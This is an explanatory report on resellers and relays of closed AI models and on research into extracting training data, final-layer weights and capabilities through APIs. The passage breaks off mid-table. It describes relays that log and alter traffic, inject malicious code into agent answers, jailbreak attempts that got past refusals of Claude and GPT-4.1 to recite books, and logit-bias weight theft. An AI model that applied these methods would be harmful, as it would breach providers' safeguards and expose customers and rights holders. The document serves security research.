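# Wrapper companies and resellers of frontier AI models: what can leak through them, and how access is controlled

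## How access to a closed model is bought, resold and relayed

A closed AI model is one that its developer runs for customers but does not hand over. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, stay on servers belonging to the developer or to a cloud company under contract. Claude from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and Gemini from Google all work this way: the customer sends text in, gets text back, and never holds a copy of the model. (The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the weights for anyone to download.)

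Many users of closed models do not deal directly with the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Some use a coding tool or chat product that another firm built on the model. Others buy from a marketplace that carries many providers' models. In countries where the provider does not sell access, people pay resellers who forward requests through accounts the resellers control. All of these sellers are intermediaries, and everything sent between the user and the model passes through them.

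### What the customer pays for

Software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests and returns answers without a person at a chat window. Providers charge for API use by the token, a unit of text of about four characters in English, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. At those rates, a request containing 20,000 tokens of source code, with a 2,000-token answer, costs 30 cents. A coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files and returns the results to it, may make many such requests in one job. The agent's built-in instructions add to the bill. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 sets of instructions from three coding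 agents and counted between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens of fixed text before anything the user typed.

Providers also sell subscriptions, which give a person or team an allowance of use for a fixed fee. A heavy subscriber can use far more than the same money would buy by the token, and resellers can profit from the difference. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026 that sellers in the Chinese resale market split a single $200 Claude subscription among several customers.

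The remaining official route is through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The customer's contract is with the cloud company, which in Amazon's case also runs the model. *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that AWS copies the model provider's software into accounts that AWS owns and the provider cannot enter. The provider therefore has no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers.

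### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a program will not build, and the agent reaches its model through an intermediary. The agent's request contains the model's name, the conversation so far, standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and any relevant files and error messages. The agent adds a key issued by the intermediary and encrypts everything before sending it.

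The customer's encrypted connection ends at the intermediary. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the intermediary decrypts the request, checks the customer's key, picks one of the provider accounts it holds, attaches that account's credential, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. This kind of forwarding leaves the whole request in plain text on the intermediary's machine, including any passwords the agent picked up from the developer's files, without anyone having to break in. The operator can copy the request, rewrite its instructions, or send it to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, a practice researchers call model substitution.

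Some of the changes an intermediary makes are ordinary. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions converting a request from one provider's format to another's, and switching to a fallback model when the customer has agreed to one. But the customer can inspect only the answer and the account records, not what the intermediary sent onward. It is even harder to detect whether the intermediary stores conversations, since it can keep every one and still return correct answers.

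The provider then receives what looks like an ordinary request. It processes the full text and sees the intermediary's account and network address, but not the developer's. Sun and colleagues traced how customer identity travels through five open-source programs for running such services and found that none of them tied each customer to a separate provider credential by default. Even an operator that tried to keep its customers separate would have trouble. Anthropic's own API isolates cached data between workspaces but not within them, and each organisation is limited to 100 workspaces, so an intermediary with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

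Pooling customers behind one credential can also leak information between them, even when the operator is honest. Providers save computation by storing the processed form of a long opening passage and reusing it when a later request begins with the same passage, and they report the reuse to the sender. Customers who share a credential may also share this cache, so one of them can learn that someone has already sent a particular text. Sun and colleagues, using only their own accounts and texts, observed this across separate accounts for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large licensed marketplace.

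What the provider keeps depends on the model and the contract. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy page for its most capable models, sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and answers, with exceptions for eligible businesses. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report in which the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at some risk. OpenAI agrees that some misuse is detectable only across many requests, but it lets eligible API customers choose zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an automated system meant to spot patterns across related requests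 without letting staff read them.

AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock for up to 30 days and may review it, and that the model provider does not receive it. Under an earlier version, customers had to agree to share data with the model provider before they could use Fable 5.

The answer returns through the intermediary, which decrypts it, can edit it, and passes it on with a model name and token count that it also controls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check tying what the client receives to what the model produced. The intermediary is not always responsible when a client gets the wrong model. Forrester notes that Anthropic itself may route Fable 5 queries about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model.

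An altered answer can misinform someone using a chat window, but a coding agent may run it as a command on the developer's own computer. Liu and colleagues tested 428 intermediaries and found that 9 inserted malicious code and 17 touched Amazon credentials planted as bait. The sample came from online storefronts and free services shared in public communities, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for licensed companies. Wu and colleagues point out that when one reseller buys from another, as happens in the Chinese market, the final response may reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it.

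Xie and colleagues built an intermediary that cannot read its customers' traffic. It keeps the unencrypted text in a sealed area of the processor that the operator cannot look into, and the customer's software verifies this area before sending anything. The local delay was about six milliseconds per request. But the operator has to choose to install it, and an operator who profits from reading the traffic presumably will not.

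### Who stands in the middle

Developers use intermediaries for ordinary, practical reasons. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists managing keys, cutting costs, having a fallback, and hiding the differences between providers behind one address. Intermediaries differ mainly in what they have agreed with the provider and in who, if anyone, can tell which customer sent a request.

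| Kind | Agreement with the provider | Who can identify the customer | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed wrapper | Yes, for a product built on the model | The wrapper company | Its own product |
| Aggregator | Yes, usually with many providers | The aggregator | One account for many models |
| Cloud platform | Yes; the platform may run the model itself | The platform | Cloud services |
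| Relay | None, or one obtained by deception | At most the relay's operator | Cheap or blocked access, possibly also customers' logs |
| Seller of stolen access | None | Often nobody | Credentials that cost the seller little or nothing |

A licensed wrapper's terms with the provider can affect the wrapper's customers. For example, Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to eligible business customers under conditions it has agreed with each product's maker.

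OpenRouter is the best-known aggregator. It reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users, according to figures cited by Sun and colleagues. OpenRouter says it records token counts and timings for every request but keeps the text only if the customer opts in. The exceptions are child-abuse screening and some models whose text OpenRouter or the provider may retain to prevent abuse. Customers who let OpenRouter use their prompts and answers to improve its product get a 1% discount. The providers it sends requests to have their own data policies, and customers can refuse any provider that may train on what they send.

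Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) describes relays that the security firm Team Cymru found by scanning the internet. The relays pool accounts and issue their own keys to customers, which hides from the provider who the users are and where they live. In China, where relays are called transfer stations, their customers don't need the foreign payment card and disguised network connection that direct use would require. A relay may also charge as little as a tenth of the official price, Qian reports. The software that most of the relays run can turn a flat-rate subscription into API access, and its latest version includes a feature for auditing prompts.

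Sellers of stolen access sit further up the same supply chain. Team Cymru's researchers told Help Net Security that the merchants who supply accounts to relays exploit promotional offers and possibly use stolen credentials. Nobody seems to know how much of the supply is stolen, and Qian says the share is difficult to verify. A stolen key can carry a lot of traffic. In one of Liu and colleagues' studies, a single leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens.

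*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "shadow APIs" from the licensed trade. It defines a shadow API as a service that gets around the provider's regional limits, sells access on its own credentials, and does not document where it sends requests. This excludes Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, which both disclose where requests go. Of the 17 services that met the definition, 15 were run by individuals whose identities the researchers could not verify.

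A contract with the provider does not prove that a relay's access is legitimate. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* summarises a Korean newspaper's report, based partly on The Information, that some resellers have set up shell companies abroad to sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or AWS. This account is third-hand and should be treated with caution. If it is right, some relays hold genuine contracts that misdescribe the customer.

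How much the provider can see does little to distinguish a relay from an authorized cloud service. Anthropic can read the text that a relay forwards to its API, but it cannot read what a law-abiding company sends to Claude on Bedrock. The difference is that AWS has a contract with its customer, keeps records for the newest models, and may review them at the provider's insistence. With a relay, only the relay's operator could do any of this, and it has the least reason to.

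### What can leak

Memorised text can leak through any of these routes. A model trained on a very large body of writing can reproduce some passages word for word, or nearly so, and those passages may be private or under copyright. A user who gets the model to produce them obtains part of the provider's training data without having access to the dataset. This harms the provider and whoever wrote or owned the text.

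Capabilities can leak by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely apply it to their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. But the big providers forbid using their outputs to train a competing model. The student learns from the teacher's answers and, when they are available, from its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers and that providers often hide or summarise. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains has to be measured by experiment.

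Customers' prompts and code also leak to the intermediary. A coding agent's logs include parts of the customer's software, its engineers' decisions, and much evidence about which answers worked. Qian reports that several Chinese developers regard these logs as the real source of a relay's profit and cheap access as the bait. She adds that it remains unverified whether operators systematically harvest and sell the logs, and to whom.

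These last two leaks can involve the same file, because a stored prompt and its answer are both a customer's private data and a training example for a student model. A relay with enough customers could in principle collect material for distillation without sending the teacher any prompts of its own, and the provider would see only requests from real users.

Everything described here uses only the text that customers send to the model and the text they get back. None of it requires access to the weights, which would let a thief run the model without anyone's permission.

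An intermediary therefore opens no new technical channel into the model. A direct customer with the same access could get the model to write anything a relay's customer can. So if intermediaries affect what leaks, they must do so by hiding who is asking, pooling the volume of many users and accounts, and keeping a copy of the traffic.

Hiding and pooling make misuse harder to detect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one relay network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and had mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. But Anthropic also said that shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata revealed the campaigns, so hiding and pooling conceal misuse only partly at best. The copy on the intermediary's server is a separate problem, because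 suspending an account does not erase it.

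## Experiments on recovering training data and model details through an API

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. It does this mostly by picking up general patterns of grammar, fact and style, but when a passage appears many times, the model can predict it better by storing it. Researchers call this memorisation, and getting the model to output the stored text is called extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats memorisation as a property of the model's weights and extraction as a property of its outputs, since a model can store text that nobody has managed to extract.

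Models memorise more when passages are repeated in training and when the models are larger. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models with about 3 billion weights memorised a passage only after training on it repeatedly, and in ordinary left-to-right training further repeats added less and less. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that in Meta's LLaMA family, 0.29% of the tokens produced by the 7-billion-weight model belonged to memorised passages, against 0.79% for the 65-billion-weight model. Models that had trained for longer also tended to output more memorised text.

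### How to show that an output is memorised

An output that looks like training data may be a common phrase or a copy of something in the prompt. Cooper gives the example of giving a chatbot the first line of a Harry Potter book and asking it to repeat the line. The chatbot will do so whether or not it was trained on the book.

The usual test for memorised text requires a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, with a text that existed before the model did. Nasr and colleagues chose this threshold after checking news articles written after the newest of their datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps of more than 25 tokens between the articles and the older text, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A further check, the negative control, runs the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. Any "memorised" passages that turn up there are false positives.

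Researchers commonly measure memorisation in two ways, which can give very different results. To test for discoverable memorisation, a researcher who has the training text gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it produces the continuation. Extractable memorisation counts the continuation only if someone without the training text can find a prompt that produces it. This second measure is closer to a real theft and harder to carry out. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, using random snippets of web text as prompts. They recovered 35% of the passages counted as memorised under the first measure.

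### ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues instead checked ChatGPT's answers against nine terabytes of searchable web text, which they merged from four public collections. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation, but the method misses any memorised text that is not in those collections.

Researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, and found that with standard prompts only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens fell within memorised passages. They then found an unusual kind of request that made the model abandon its trained chat behaviour and sometimes produce raw training text, which raised the rate of memorised output about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 different passages that the model had memorised word for word. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. They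 also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised ones in 16.9%.

A statistical estimate from the same data suggested that at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences could be extracted. The researchers thought the real total was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this is a guess that assumes ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo 6B at much larger volumes. There is better evidence that the basic count was too low. When the researchers searched by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their own nine terabytes of data.

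A follow-up test explains why nobody had noticed the memorisation. The researchers took the 1,000 longest memorised passages that ChatGPT had already output and prompted it for them the usual way, by giving it the beginning of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them. A related model that was not trained for conversation, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%. Chat training had changed how the model responded to prompts without removing the memorised text.

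Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it but don't describe what OpenAI changed. Their companion post, *extracting training data from chatgpt*, argues that a provider could fairly easily block this particular request by training the model to refuse it or by filtering it out. The memorised text would still be in the weights, and another request might extract it.

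*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two attacks that undo a model's chat training and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. Cooper, a co-author, describes experiments from the same project that used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer supplies. Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and the altered model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised before the fine-tuning.

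### Whole books from 2025 models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers first used a simple automated jailbreak, which tries to get round a model's refusals by sending many altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

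Ahmed and colleagues measure success by near-verbatim recall, *m*/|*B*|, where |*B*| is the number of words in the book and *m* is the number recovered in the right order. A passage counts towards *m* only if it contains at least 100 matching words, with small gaps allowed. This is well above the usual 37-word minimum. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage | Recall |
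|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words | 4.0% |

These numbers should not be taken as typical. The researchers mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily, and even so most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, and the out-of-copyright *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. One of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with every model, as did the negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

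The table can't be used to rank the models either, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each one and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text.

The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since had successors, and it would take new tests to find out whether those can be made to recite books as easily.

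### A disputed result from fine-tuning

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claims that fine-tuning can bring out as much as 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's books, then tested each model on a book left out of the tuning. They split that book into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each at half its length, and asked the tuned model to write the original passage from the summary, 100 times for each summary. For *Gone Girl*, the measured share of the text reproduced rose from 6.2% without fine-tuning to about 35% in each of the three models.

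Cooper objects that the coverage measure counts any run of five matching words, which is short enough to occur by chance. The summaries also give the model names, events and much of the wording. The researchers discounted exact five-word overlaps with the summary, but a model could still rearrange the supplied words into a match. They did not test books published after the models' training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no verbatim run longer than 18 words. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage is between 20% and 51%, although no answer contained a matching run of more than 20 words from its own excerpt.

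Cooper co-wrote the ChatGPT and book studies described above and so has a stake in how the field measures memorisation. But the objections are persuasive, and they rest on the study's own numbers. The coverage percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of how much of a book the model memorised. However, Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. The longest ran to about 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

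### One layer of a model's weights

An API can leak some of a model's weights as well as text, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

The attack relies on the final steps of a language model's calculation. Given a prompt, the model produces a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary contains about 100,000 tokens, while *h* in the original LLaMA models is between 4,096 and 8,192.

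Each list of scores has *l* entries, but the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions because each is the product of the same matrix **W** and a list of *h* numbers. If someone collects more than *h* lists, the number of independent directions stops growing at *h*, which is the model's width. The same data also gives **W**, except for an unknown *h* × *h* transformation that the outputs cannot fully determine.

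The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores. But some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By using both features, a customer could reconstruct the remaining scores.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada (width 1,024) for about $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for about $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

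The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is just under 2% of the weights. In the 65-billion-weight version, it is about 0.4%. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath. They also saw no immediate practical use for what they recovered, beyond learning the model's width, which often indicates its overall size.

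OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues list several possible defences but don't say which ones each company adopted. A provider could remove the option to make chosen tokens more or less likely, or stop customers from using it together with the option to see token probabilities. The second change alone would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

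### What an intermediary adds to these attacks

Using an intermediary gives very little advantage in the book experiments. Recovering three-quarters of a novel from Gemini took 171 requests and cost less than $3, which any ordinary account could manage. A rate limit low enough to prevent it would also hinder coding agents, and a ban would probably come too late. The content of the requests and answers did trigger interruptions. GPT-4.1 refused to continue, and Gemini's API sometimes returned empty answers with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers got around some of these obstacles, but an intermediary wouldn't help with them because they don't depend on who the customer is.

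The jailbreaks are easier to spot. GPT-4.1 received more than 5,000 garbled versions of one request before it complied, which should stand out in a single account's records but would be scattered across an account pool. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT falls somewhere in between. One account could have sent the $200 of queries, but extracting anywhere near the estimated gigabyte would have required sending the same strange request on a very large scale, which limits or bans could have stopped.

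Stealing the final layer takes by far the most requests. Carlini and colleagues put the number at up to 20 million for ada and 400 million for gpt-3.5-turbo. If a provider allowed ten requests a second per account, for example, the larger job would take one account about 15 months and 1,000 accounts about eleven hours. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how often customers could adjust token scores for any one prompt, but to stop an attacker from using many accounts, the provider would have to pool the queries of all its users, which creates a privacy risk. If the provider instead changes the API so that it no longer returns the necessary numbers, extra accounts don't help, since an intermediary can only pass on what it receives.

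To run a fine-tuning attack, the customer has to create a modified model inside a provider account, which a relay that only forwards requests does not allow. The attacks also take many requests. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* alone took about two million and cost around $11,500.

It is also unclear why anyone would use a relay to extract memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that published books are easier to pirate in other ways. Unpublished text would be more valuable, but a thief has no copy to compare it with and so can't easily tell a real passage from an invented one. Nasr and colleagues tested a statistical score for identifying real passages in ChatGPT's output, and they could find somewhat more than 30% of the passages it picked out on the web. That is enough to make private data in a training set a real concern, but most of what a thief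 extracted would be unconfirmed.

### When a customer's text becomes training data

Memorisation poses a different risk to an intermediary's customers. If someone trains another model on the operator's logs, a stranger might later get that model to repeat part of the logs. Researchers can test whether a model memorises its fine-tuning text, but the results depend heavily on the method.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) looked at LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Models tuned this way were highly resistant to extraction of the tuning data, even under a loose definition of memorisation. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a wider range of methods. When fine-tuning changed the model's weights, larger models memorised considerably more. When it only adjusted a prompt,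 memorisation stayed low at every size. But this study used membership tests, which try to determine whether a given text was in the training data, and a model can reveal that without reciting the text.

Once a model has memorised something, later training may not remove it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that after fine-tuning, the medical model Meditron-7B still reproduced about 70% of the exact passages it had memorised in its earlier medical training. It had also memorised a small number of new passages from the fine-tuning data. ChatGPT's memorised web text had also survived its chat training. A company that trained a model on customers' logs could therefore not rely on later fine-tuning to remove them.

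Coding logs may be unusually easy for a model to memorise, because an agent sends the conversation so far with each new request. A file that the agent opens at the start of a job can therefore appear in dozens of logged requests, and repetition makes memorisation likely. A careful trainer would remove the duplicates, but that may not be enough. Nasr and colleagues extracted only slightly less text from Pythia, an open model family, when its developers had removed duplicate documents from the training data.

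A customer's prompt is less exposed if the new model learns to produce only the answers in the log, although a coding agent's answers often contain the customer's code. In one training set-up in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), the model learns to produce prompts as well as answers, which puts both at risk.

None of these studies traced a real customer's text from an intermediary's log to another model's answers, so they support the separate steps of this route but not the whole route. A company that suspected such a leak would have trouble proving it. If a model reproduced 50 or more tokens of the company's private code, that would be good evidence that the code was in the training data, but it would not show how the code got there. The same file might have leaked from a public repository, a contractor or another supplier's records.

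## Experiments on how much capability passes through a model's answers

Training a model on another model's answers can pass on skill as well as stored text. A student model trained on thousands of worked solutions may learn to solve problems that appear in none of them. How much it learns depends partly on what the provider's API returns and partly on how capable the student already was.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation today is often a way of making training data. She said it can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but cannot copy a model wholesale (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

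### What the student learns to match

Classical distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. Let *T*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* at position *t*, and *S*ₜ(*v*) the student's probability for the same token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

full loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ *T*ₜ(*v*) log *S*ₜ(*v*)

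where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, meaning the single token *y*ₜ that the teacher picked at each position. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out the objective that remains. For one answer, it is

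text loss = −Σₜ log *S*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

and the trainer adds this up over all the answers collected. It is the ordinary next-token objective, applied to text that the teacher wrote.

Suppose that at one position in an answer the teacher has a 70% chance of writing "so", a 20% chance of "but" and a 10% chance of "then", while the student's chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. The full loss pushes the student towards 70, 20 and 10. If the teacher writes "so", the answer doesn't show that "but" was also reasonable. The text loss at that position is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student can reduce it to zero by giving "so" a probability of 100%.

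If the teacher wrote from the same point many times, the text losses would average out to the full loss. The customer could therefore obtain the missing information in principle, but would have to pay for every repeat.

A teacher model can also write the questions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual question-and-answer pairs and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style.

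A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes many answers to a hard question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better kind of answer more likely. For maths and programming, a simple program can often check the result. For other tasks, a strong model can do the grading. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, repeats Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude this way. A student trained on grades doesn't imitate the teacher's text, so hiding the teacher's reasoning would not prevent this kind of training as long as the scores remain accurate.

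### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim on three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of training text.

The researchers built their general-purpose training set from conversations that ChatGPT users had already posted online, including about 50,000 from a sharing website. They didn't need OpenAI's API for this set, so closing every suspicious account would not have stopped them.

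In the first evaluation, a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

The difference was mostly style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. For comparison, a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers were not experts and often missed mistakes that were stated confidently.

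Narrow imitation worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before any imitation, 15 after training on the general conversations, and 27 after training on the 6,000 questions ChatGPT had written in the test's style. The targeted training closed about two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT, which scored 31. For the 7-billion-weight model, which rose from 17 to 22, it closed about a third.

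Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Moving to a larger base model improved the students' scores far more than adding imitation data did. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods. ChatGPT at that time did not write long reasoning traces before answering, so the students had none to learn from.

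The students did pick up some of ChatGPT's caution, producing less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline in a similar way. This may not hold for students trained on other material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often lack the teacher's safe behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks. A set of maths solutions contains few refusals to imitate, which would explain the difference.

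### Training on the teacher's reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with open weights and visible reasoning traces, and used R1's answers to train smaller models. Savani and colleagues cite this work as evidence that distillation gives large gains at a fraction of the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. The training set can also be very small. *s1* (2025) used about 1,000 examples to train a reasoning model. So few examples can't contain much new mathematics, so the student model presumably already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to apply it at length.

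Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured what the traces add to the answers. They put 10,000 problems to R1 and trained two students on different parts of what it wrote. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. These are the percentages they got right on competition maths (MATH500), a mix of maths, physics and chemistry (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

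| Training material | Maths: Qwen | Maths: Llama | Science: Qwen | Science: Llama | Code: Qwen | Code: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on full traces worked far better than training on answers alone. Qwen got worse on all three tests when it trained only on answers. But the gains from traces were uneven. In maths, Llama improved by 17.5 points and Qwen by only one, probably because, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, Qwen's developers had already tuned it for that kind of test. In programming, Llama got worse whatever it trained on, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the mathematical style of the traces and to differences in answer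 format.

A developer could also train a model with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's answers. Researchers have disagreed about which works better. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) list studies on both sides and cite DeepSeek-R1 as one in which the better method depended on the size of the model. They compared the two methods on the same base models with the same questions. For most of the students, the teacher was a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

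Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every base model the researchers tried except one 7-billion-weight maths model. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but they could test it only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

Their explanation uses pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@*k* more when *k* was large. The text loss is very high wherever the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to spread its probability over more kinds of solution, including some it would hardly ever have produced before. Many of its attempts are still wrong. Reinforcement learning can then make the correct ones more common, but it has few correct solutions to reinforce if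 the student almost never produces one.

The ranking may not hold for much stronger teachers. A 14-billion-weight model is well short of the frontier, and a student might gain more from a better one. The finding about combining distillation with reinforcement learning matters more here, because developers already train this way. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek went through three cycles of distillation followed by reinforcement learning. A closed model's answers could replace the training material in the distillation step.

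### When the provider hides the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return a summary of a model's reasoning with the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a helper model could turn the answers and summaries into reasoning traces that a student model could learn from. These traces did not need to match the hidden reasoning.

They first tried this with R1 as the teacher, because they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. They also built the helper from a much weaker model's traces, as someone copying a frontier model would probably have to do. Qwen's science score rose from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain it got from R1's real traces. Llama's gain in maths was a little under half of what it got from the real traces.

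They then used GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides. Their results need careful reading:

| Training material | Maths: Qwen | Maths: Llama | Science: Qwen | Science: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
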